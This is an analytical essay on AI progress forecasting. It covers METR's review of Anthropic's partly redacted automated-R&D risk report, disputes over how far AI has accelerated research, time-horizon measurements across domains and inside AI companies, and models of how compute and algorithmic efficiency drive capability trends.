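Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to say so when it did. METR states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the details could speed up other AI developers. METR could still freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

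The redactions leave readers with a benchmark trend that varies from 1.1 to 2.9 and METR's statement that the redacted evidence supports about 2. According to a summary by Globaia, METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so someone who saw all of it could still disagree with METR.

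In August, Anthropic's public risk report said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what the public version left out. The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

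A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Under the version in force since July 2026, the company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has also crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

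### A jump at Mythos or a steeper slope

The dispute over METR's graph is mostly about Claude Mythos, a family of models larger than Opus, previously Anthropic's largest. If the larger family brought a one-off gain, a straight line fitted across that jump would look steep even if progress was equally fast before and after.

METR's trend since October 2025 rises by about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend must have risen by about 15. A jump of 14 points could produce the whole difference over one year. Models released after Mythos would then go back to gaining 15 points a year.

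Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit this story, although he was always sceptical of it. He argues that the unreleased models rule it out because they continue the steeper trend. Anthropic's estimate in its Haiku 5.5 system card was about 1.7. METR's is higher mainly because it includes these newer models.

Some independent evidence supports a jump in at least one field, cybersecurity. Epoch AI built a version of the ECI from cybersecurity tests and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 2 to 3 months ahead. Mythos Preview's result depended on the version, since the one Anthropic gave to outside partners in April was much stronger than an earlier internal one.

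In *dprkay's Shortform*, the blogger dprkay (2026) tried combining the two explanations by having an AI model redraw METR's graph with different models and trend lines. With Sonnet models left out, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from using Mythos, raised the figure to 1.69.

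| Models and method | Later slope divided by earlier slope |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, up to Mythos Preview, three break dates | 1.86 to 4.3 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7 |
| METR, with newer unreleased models, break in October 2025 | 1.9 |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, the same with a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

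Every figure in the table is above 1, so it is much better established that progress sped up than by how much. At 1.63 times the old pace of 15 points a year, scores rise 12.2 points in six months, and at 1.9 times they rise 14.3. The gap of about 2 points is hardly bigger than the 1.6 to 1.7 points that dprkay finds between what look like versions of the same model. Six months of scores are therefore too few to distinguish the two rates, though a return to the old pace would have brought only 7.5 points in that time.

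The acceleration remains even when Mythos is left out altogether. The line dprkay drew mainly through Opus models rises by 34.8 points a year in the later period, faster than the 27 to 29 points for Mythos. The two slopes can't both last, because Opus would soon overtake Mythos, the larger family. dprkay suspects that the Opus models are catching up partly by learning from Mythos's output.

dprkay's own guess is that the pace is now about twice the old one but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. This seems to me a fair reading of the public data, and it's well inside METR's range. dprkay adds that the error bars are big enough for the apparent pattern to be noise.

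### What caused Anthropic's break

METR estimates that progress is now 1.9 times the old pace and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the contributions simply add together, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also says other factors probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025, which is easier to reconcile with Anthropic's account of the human advances behind Mythos Preview.

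Another possible explanation is reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, breaks the ECI record down by developer. The 2024 break appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models roughly doubled in late 2025, a similar increase, and the ordinary ECI shows this without any internal data. The industry's best score has therefore not doubled its pace twice. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's break may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, arriving a year later.

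This could also explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. OpenAI was already on its faster line for much of the earlier period, so the combined trend had less room to speed up. METR's time horizons, which include every developer, are also consistent with this explanation because they show no obvious second break after 2024, though the change of suite makes this a weak test.

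nostalgebraist's account is a serious challenge to the claim about AI's role, but it leaves the measured acceleration at Anthropic intact. It also has trouble explaining why METR, after seeing Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning, still gave AI most of the credit for the *current* pace. METR's reasons for that judgement are among the redacted evidence, so outsiders can't settle the question from the report.

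Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should see a large effect too. OpenAI's figures show its researchers using about ten times as many tokens as in July, while the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. This is a weak reason to doubt that AI doubled Anthropic's pace, because a shortage of compute can limit the number of experiments even while their quality improves.

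## Other kinds of work: different fields, judgment and daily use

Most of the evidence so far comes from software tasks with clear instructions and a program that scores the result, and few jobs are like that. If Joel Becker is right that AI's abilities are at different levels but improve at similar rates, a forecaster can apply the rate of improvement METR measured to other kinds of work and only has to find the current level. Data from other fields, from workers and from inside AI companies now allow some tests of his claim.

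### Horizons in other fields

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks, mostly using scores that were already public. These are their results for the best models of early to mid-2025:

| Kind of work | Benchmarks | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests, science questions | METR's tasks, LiveCodeBench, MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
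| Operating a computer | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla's driving software | – | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | no meaningful horizon | – |

METR's tasks fall in the middle of the first group, so its horizons and doubling times aren't peculiar to its suite. Computer use fits Becker's picture of parallel lines. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or just under two years at four months per doubling. The OSWorld paper traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so clumsy tools may explain part of the gap, but they don't obviously explain the low horizon on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure.

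Self-driving is an exception, with a doubling time of 20 months. That rate brings an eightfold improvement in five years, whereas doubling every four months would bring about a 33,000-fold improvement. METR used a different method for the Tesla data, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the method alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. METR didn't find growth clearly slower than exponential in any of the fields.

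### How the missing data affect the slopes

Most benchmarks publish only an overall score, and one number can't determine both a model's horizon and how steeply its success falls with task length. For these benchmarks, METR assumed the average steepness on its own tasks, a β of about 0.6. If every task on a benchmark took people the same time t, a model with a score of s would have this horizon h:

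log₂ h = log₂ t + (1/β) · ln(s/(1 − s))

A model that scores 50% on ten-minute tasks has a ten-minute horizon whatever β is. A model that scores 80% on the same tasks has a horizon of 50 minutes if β is 0.6, but only 22 minutes if β is 1.2. From the first model to the second, the horizon doubles 2.3 times if β is 0.6, and half as many times if β is 1.2. A wrong guess about β therefore changes the estimated growth rate of the horizon as well as its estimated length.

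METR could check its guess of 0.6 for β on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, because that benchmark reports separate scores for easy, medium and hard questions. The true β was much higher, and the shortcut made the estimated horizon grow too fast. The shortcut was more accurate on METR's own tasks, where it gave horizons within a factor of two of the original ones. OSWorld didn't report scores by difficulty, so its slope is especially uncertain.

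The human times can also affect the slope. The AIME is an American maths contest with 15 questions in 180 minutes. Kwa, who had taken it four times, assumed that the longest question should take five times as long as the shortest, which gives about 5 minutes for the shortest and 24 minutes for the longest. To allow for people who fail, METR then divided each time by the estimated chance that a contestant who gets about ten questions right would answer that question correctly. It put this chance at 98% for the first question and 10% for the last, so the first stayed at about 5 minutes but the last rose to four hours.

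The range of the exam therefore grows from 2.3 doublings to 5.6. The correction is reasonable, since 24 minutes understates the difficulty of a question that nine in ten people fail to solve. But without it, the exam's doubling time would be around seven months instead of three.

METR also warns that people may choose to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, and that these benchmarks are easy to train on because they are cheap to run and score. Management and nursing are two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States, but these benchmarks test hardly any of the skills they require.

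### Where length hardly affects difficulty

A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder. On Video-MME, a test of video understanding, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for those between 30 minutes and an hour. If typical lengths in the two groups were 1 and 45 minutes, the odds of success fell by only 13% with each doubling of length, compared with about half on METR's tasks. Extending the Video-MME trend would put the 50% horizon above 1,000 minutes, far longer than any video in the test.

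Irrelevant footage might have hidden a real effect of length, so METR tried CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video that matter for the answer. GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points for each doubling of the relevant footage, and the confidence interval included zero. METR's explanation is that longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning, because the questions stay about the same length. People can also skip most of the footage, so a video's length isn't a good measure of how long the task takes them.

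Pay was also a poor proxy for difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs, o1's success had no significant relation to how much a job paid. METR had expected one because the jobs seem similar to its own software tasks. In such cases, METR suggests reporting the percentage of tasks passed instead of a time horizon.

### Labour-market tasks graded by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found gradual progress on tasks closer to office work. The researchers took more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They kept tasks that a language model could attempt in text, and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers.

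Their title contrasts two ways AI might take over work. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from failing to succeeding at a narrow group of tasks. In a rising tide, it improves gradually on many tasks at once. On a graph of success against task length, a wave is a steep curve moving towards longer tasks, and a tide is a shallow curve moving up. Mertens and colleagues found mostly rising tides, meaning success depended only weakly on task length.

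On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The success rate on METR's tasks rose far more over the same period. If the odds of success are roughly a model's horizon divided by the task's length, GPT-4o, with a 5-minute horizon, would have passed about 5% of METR's 90-minute tasks in May 2024, and GPT-5, with a 214-minute horizon, would have passed about 70% in August 2025.

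Models reached a similar success rate on the two kinds of task, but their odds of success rose about 1.6-fold on the labour-market tasks and more than 40-fold on METR's. Workers judging an ordinary piece of writing may also accept an imperfect answer, which even the older models could give, while a program that scores software usually gives no credit for a nearly correct one.

Converting the labour-market figures into a doubling time requires knowing how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If this steepness, β, is 0.6, as METR found, the rise from 60% to 70% would imply that the horizon doubled every 20 months, compared with every three and a half months if β is 0.1. Because the doubling time depends so heavily on β, the percentages are the better measure of this slow improvement.

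If recent trends persist, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to complete most text-based tasks at "minimally sufficient quality" with success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030. Extending the earlier gain gives a similar figure, with success on the 90-minute tasks reaching about 93% in mid-2030 if the odds keep growing by the same factor each year. The forecast doesn't cover physical work, or text-based work that has to be better than acceptable.

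### Grading the whole result

Automated tests check only what their author thought to test. METR (2025) used 18 real issues from two open-source software projects to examine how much that matters. Fifteen came from a project with 8 million lines of code and three from one with 100,000. The projects' maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. Every issue already had tests from the programmer who fixed it, so METR could compare test results with a judgment of the work as a whole.

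Agents did substantially worse under the second standard, according to METR's page on time horizons. METR chose the shortest issues first, which should have favoured the agents. The gap also helps explain why AI tools slowed down developers working on similar projects in an earlier METR trial, since code that passes its tests can still need a lot of repair.

This is evidence about the level of ability, not its growth. METR would have to repeat the comparison with several generations of models to find out whether the gap is closing. If a fixed share of the work that passes its tests is unacceptable for other reasons, growth would be much the same under either kind of grading. If training mostly teaches models to pass tests, the gap would widen.

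### Tasks that need judgment

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

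METR tested judgment more directly in its November 2026 update. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR had given Claude Opus 5.5 a similar test in September, using LMCA, a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had already rated (METR, 2026).

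The evaluation designs had nevertheless improved. METR rated those from the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while designs from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". If the staff found none of the designs useful, a design can clear the bar without being useful. Two grades a year apart show improvement but can't give a doubling time, because nobody knows how many doublings separate "clearly below" from "borderline above". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

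One practical reason for this is that a skilled person has to spend time scoring each attempt at a research design, while a program can score thousands of attempts at almost no cost. The need for human scoring also makes these tasks hard to use for reinforcement learning, so progress on them could be slower as well as harder to measure. METR now often limits its conclusions accordingly. For example, METR (2026) calls Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks".

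### What OpenAI and Google see in daily use

AI companies can observe agents doing work that their staff need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

That description allows for a lot of human help. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. If the success rate were 60%, for example, the agent would have completed less than 30% of the tasks alone. OpenAI's charts also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If many of those were failures, the published rates are too high.

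A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), describes how unevenly the agents perform. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

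If the two kinds of task took people equally long, 79% and 25% would correspond to horizons about 16 times apart at METR's usual β of 0.6. The checks may well be shorter, which would explain some of the difference. So even within one company and one profession, the choice of tasks can shift a horizon by the equivalent of more than a year of progress on METR's plot.

In October 2026, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. Agents had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Large gains on separate tasks can produce a smaller gain in the whole process, because the parts that still need people limit its speed.

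### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam used the OpenAI figures, together with data from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. Naam compares horizons at 80% success. Each figure below is a benchmark estimate or forecast divided by the horizon on a company's own work:

| Estimate or forecast | Compared with OpenAI's work | Compared with Google's work |
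|---|---|---|
| Benchmark horizon for matching models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Benchmark horizon of the best model, 1 September 2026 | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |

Naam puts the best model's benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, so the ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The top row is the fairest test of whether benchmarks exaggerate, because it compares like with like. The ratios in the second row are about four times larger, most likely because the best model on that date came from another company.

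The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation. Naam's source converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons, and no one had measured an 80% horizon that long. On METR's curve, the 50% horizon is about four times the 80% horizon, so the same model would have a 50% horizon of over 100 hours, more than three times the longest task in TH1.1. If the conversion is inaccurate for horizons this long, the ratios based on it are inaccurate too.

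But OpenAI's own data make the gap hard to dismiss. Success rates of 80% on 12-minute tasks and 46% on tasks of two to four hours together put the 50% horizon at a little over two hours. GPT-6 Astra's TH2 result was about a work week. If OpenAI's staff were using models about that strong, the gap at 50% success is close to 19-fold.

### Are the two horizons comparable?

Part of the gap arises because METR times people new to a project, while a company naturally thinks of how long its own staff would take. Dividing the 33-fold gap by the rough 5-to-18-fold difference between METR's contractors and its maintainers leaves a gap of between 2 and 7 times. This difference could be the largest part of the explanation, although OpenAI's staff may not know every project as well as a maintainer does.

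Naam's addendum lists impossible tasks among the objections readers raised. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, but an employee may ask an agent for something that no one could do with the data or permissions available. A small share of such requests has a large effect at 80% success:

| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon, relative to a set with none | 50% horizon, relative to a set with none |
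|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 15% | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.6 |

The table uses METR's logistic curve with a β of 0.7. When a fifth of tasks are impossible, an agent must complete all the others to reach 80% overall. The curve never quite reaches 100%, however short the task, so the 80% horizon falls to zero. The 50% horizon changes far less, which is a reason to prefer it for judging the size of the gap.

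Neither adjustment shows that the internal figures are wrong. An employer cares whether agents finish the jobs staff give them, including badly specified ones, and a 12-minute horizon may describe that well. But a horizon measured on OpenAI's internal work is a poor estimate of the same model's horizon on METR's tasks, and vice versa.

### Level or slope

If internal horizons were shorter than benchmark horizons but grew at the same rate, the gap would be a fixed delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or about 18 months at TH2's pace of 3.6 months per doubling. If internal horizons doubled half as fast, they would take about three years to reach today's benchmark horizons, which would by then have grown much longer.

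Naam argues that the slopes do differ, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's line would predict. This half of the critique is more important, but the evidence for it is thinner. Four months at TH2's pace amount to 1.1 doublings. On a curve as shallow as OpenAI's figures imply, that would raise success on two-to-four-hour tasks only from 35% to about 46%.

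A change in the mix of tasks could easily hide a gain of that size. OpenAI's September report says agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. If, as the models improve, staff give agents harder tasks of the same length, the success rate at each length will rise more slowly than ability. The success rate could also rise faster than ability, because people learn which requests agents handle well and may stop making the others.

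Epoch AI's results give some independent evidence that AI is improving at different rates in different kinds of work. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on the fourth, WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that gives models no external tools. It notes that companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of set-up. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a speed-up.

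Becker's parallel lines fit computer use reasonably well and self-driving badly, and the labour-market tasks have no useful time horizon. For research inside AI companies, there is good evidence for the lower level, but four months of data is too little to tell whether the trend is slower or staff have changed what they ask agents to do.

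## What drives the lines

Developers improve models by spending more on training and by getting more out of what they spend. A straight line against dates therefore requires some regularity in those inputs, or in how capabilities respond to them.

### Effective compute

Researchers multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get a single quantity called effective compute. They measure efficiency against an older reference method. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the compute, its efficiency is 3, and a training run that uses it for 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 operations.

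Suppose the logarithm of the time horizon rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

log H = a + γ · (log A + log C)

Here H is the horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute, and a and γ are constants. If A and C each grow by a constant factor every year, log A and log C each rise by a fixed amount every year. So does log H, which makes its plot against dates a straight line.

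For example, let compute grow 4.5 times a year and efficiency 3 times. For γ, take 0.454, which Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated from two families of open models. Starting from a one-hour horizon:

| Year | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 hour |
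| 1 | 4.5 | 3 | 13.5 | 3.3 hours |
| 2 | 20 | 9 | 182 | 10.6 hours |
| 3 | 91 | 27 | 2,460 | 35 hours |

With these three inputs, the horizon doubles every 7.0 months, which matches the pace METR originally found for 2019 to 2025. The match is partly luck, because all three inputs are uncertain. The doubling time would be 9.1 months if γ were 0.35 and 5.8 months if γ were 0.55.

The line can also stay straight when neither input grows steadily. If compute growth fell to 3 times a year while efficiency growth rose to 4.5 times, effective compute would still grow 13.5 times a year.

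### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the compute for training frontier models has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect this and other published figures, and warn that data on training compute since 2024 are scarce. The other inputs have grown more slowly or at about the same rate:

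| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Frontier training compute | 4 to 5 times |
| Total AI chip capacity | about 3.3 times |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times |
| Staff at frontier companies, 2023 to 2025 | 2 to 3 times |

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Revenue pays for some of this. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026. But Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors, rather than customers, supply most of these companies' budgets.

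Training runs can't outgrow the chip supply forever. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year and the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold, the largest run's share of the world's chips rises by 36% a year and triples in about three and a half years. Longer runs would only delay the limit. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit compute growth in future.

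### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure because researchers have to infer it from results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year. Over the full period, it rose about 22,000-fold.

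Quite different methods have given similar estimates of algorithmic progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the price of reaching a given benchmark score, which fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. To isolate the effect of algorithms, it uses only open models, whose prices depend less on competition, and divides out the falling cost of hardware. That leaves an improvement of about 3 times a year. Whitfill and colleagues divided the growth rate of METR's time horizons by γ and subtracted the growth rate of compute, which gave 3.5 times a year, with a confidence interval from 1.9 to 37.

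That interval reflects the uncertainty better than the agreement between the central estimates does. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the true rate may be ten times a year or more, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. Ho also suspects that much of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms.

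At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the smallest amount of compute that any model has used to reach each level of capability. This measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to repeat what somebody has already done. Repeating a result is easier than achieving it first because developers can copy methods and train on stronger models' output, so progress could be 60× per year for catching up and much slower at the frontier.

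The horizon trend doesn't show which estimate is right. If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, effective compute would grow 45-fold a year, and a γ of 0.31 would produce the same seven-month doubling time.

### When one invention looks like a steady stream

Most of these estimates assume that an improvement gives the same multiplier in small training runs as in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this assumption is wrong for the most important improvements. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain one improvement at a time, by removing improvements from small Transformers and measuring how much more compute the models then needed.

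Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, they made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network developers used before 2017. That figure includes the gain from the Transformer itself. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, which is too high because some improvements partly do the same job. Adding other studies' estimates for better data and other changes not covered by these tests brought the total to about 76 times, still nearly 300 times too small.

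Comparing the two designs at different scales revealed the missing gain. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending both lines to the training budgets of 2023 put the Transformer's advantage at a factor of 352. Switching from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data to Hoffmann's added a factor of 3.7, and everything else added a factor of 2.6. The product is about 3,360, and the switches to the Transformer and to Hoffmann's rule account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

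The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing after its invention only because compute budgets grew. With compute rising 4.1 times a year, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a modern Transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, which compounds to a 19-fold gain in six years without any new ideas. But measured against an ordinary Transformer, the same series of models has a constant 2-fold advantage, which comes from one design change. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the mistake of seeing one algorithm pull further ahead of an old reference point and concluding that researchers must be finding new ones.

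The factor of 352 is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent far more effort learning to scale Transformers than LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues had found only negligible changes in the scaling exponents in their own data, but compute and release dates rise together among published models, so it is hard to tell from such data whether a gain came from new methods or from scale. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in exponents by 25% either way. Their study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became important.

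If they are right, steady growth in compute produces much of the apparently steady growth in efficiency. The two inputs to effective compute would then be linked, and a slowdown in one would slow the other.

### Why the total might be smooth

Inventions arrive irregularly, so steady spending doesn't by itself explain a smooth line.

One possible reason for the steady progress is that many small improvements average out. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of independent improvements, each of which typically varies by as much as its average size. The yearly total would then vary by about 10% with a hundred improvements and by 50% with four. Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes supplied most of the gain they could explain up to 2023, which counts against this explanation for that period. The explanation may be more plausible today, because large companies run many research projects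 at once.

A series of overlapping S-curves can also add up to a straight line. Many methods run into a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run on AI chips, which can at most double in speed if they already reach 50% of the hardware's limit. Suppose each new method multiplies the horizon by 8 over three years and then stops helping, and a new method starts every year. The horizon would double three times a year indefinitely, although no single method lasts. If one arrived late, progress would slow and then surge, which is roughly what METR's plot shows between GPT-4 and the models of late 2024. But almost any record can be split into S-curves after the fact, and this account predicts a straight line only if new methods keep arriving on time, which it doesn't explain.

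Developers may supply part of the reason by working on whatever is holding them back. Cunningham and colleagues consider training that depends on two processes whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and A is the overall efficiency. If A₁ is 1 and A₂ is 10, doubling A₂ raises A by 5%, while doubling A₁ raises it by 83%. A sensible company therefore improves the less efficient process until it catches up, then turns to the other. Each process improves in jumps, but overall efficiency rises more smoothly. OpenAI's shift from pre-training to reasoning models, and then back to pre-training in 2026, fits this pattern. On joelbkr, Becker similarly expects companies to choose fields roughly in order of cost-effectiveness.

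It is also possible that horizons follow training data, and that dates matter only because developers gather more data every year. Toby Ord treats a long task as a chain of steps. If a model can't handle 2% of such steps, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 34 steps. If it can't handle 1%, the task can have 69 steps. Halving the share therefore doubles the horizon. If the share falls as a power of the amount of relevant data, and the data grow by a constant factor each year, the horizon grows exponentially.

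On this account, progress should be fastest in software and mathematics, where a program can generate and check practice problems, and slow wherever examples are expensive to collect. Slow progress in self-driving loosely fits this prediction. But the idea is hard to test because outsiders don't know how much relevant data the companies have for each field. It also leaves out the gains a model makes by reasoning for longer with the same training.

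### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues built a model to estimate how much of the horizon trend would survive if compute grew more slowly. They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, and that algorithmic efficiency improves at the rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

where E is the compute spent on experiments. A positive β means that each further percentage gain gets harder to find, and λ measures how much more experimentation helps. Experiments are a large expense: by one estimate, they took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs took only 10%.

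Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If efficiency grows faster than that, new ideas become harder to find and growth slows. If it grows more slowly, the growing supply of experiments speeds it up. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that half of any deviation disappears within months, which is another reason to expect smooth lines.

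They also assume that compute for training and for experiments stay in proportion. The growth rate of the horizon is then

g_H = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g_compute

where both growth rates are logarithmic. With γ at 0.454 and λ/β at 0.95, an estimate they cite for OpenAI, horizons grow at 0.89 times the rate of compute. If compute grows 4 times a year, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months. If compute growth falls to 2 times a year, half the logarithmic rate, the horizon doubles every 13.6 months. It would have slowed only to about 9 months if algorithmic progress had continued regardless.

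To estimate dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, as reported in 2025, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028. Under those forecasts, an AI with a one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining doublings happen at the slower pace. For instance, if the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14, a milestone three doublings away is 21 months late, and one nine doublings away is more than five years late.

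Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in size but share a training method, the logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope gave an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after a correction for models trained on an inefficient amount of data for their size. But the points levelled off slightly at the top. If the forecast allows for that curve, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

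The assumption that only compute limits algorithmic progress has some support. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth would then slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

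Recent data fit the model badly. Under this equation, compute would have to grow nearly 14-fold a year for the horizon to double every 3.6 months, as it does on TH2. None of the measured inputs has grown that fast, so something else must have raised the return on compute since 2024. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate. Becker, a co-author of the model, now thinks AI will probably reach remarkable milestones before a compute slowdown has time to matter. He also says the assumption that all algorithmic progress depends on compute was perhaps too aggressive.

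### Research done by AI

The model also assumes that the contribution from AI's own research work is not large, but that contribution is growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

How much this extra labour helps depends on whether it can make up for a shortage of experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes research output with a standard economic formula. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

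F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is research compute, L is labour, and σ is how easily one replaces the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K times L. Holding compute fixed, it gives these increases in research output:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times |

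With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double output. σ is the most important number in this debate, but its value is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues call the existing attempt to measure it from changes in relative prices inconclusive.

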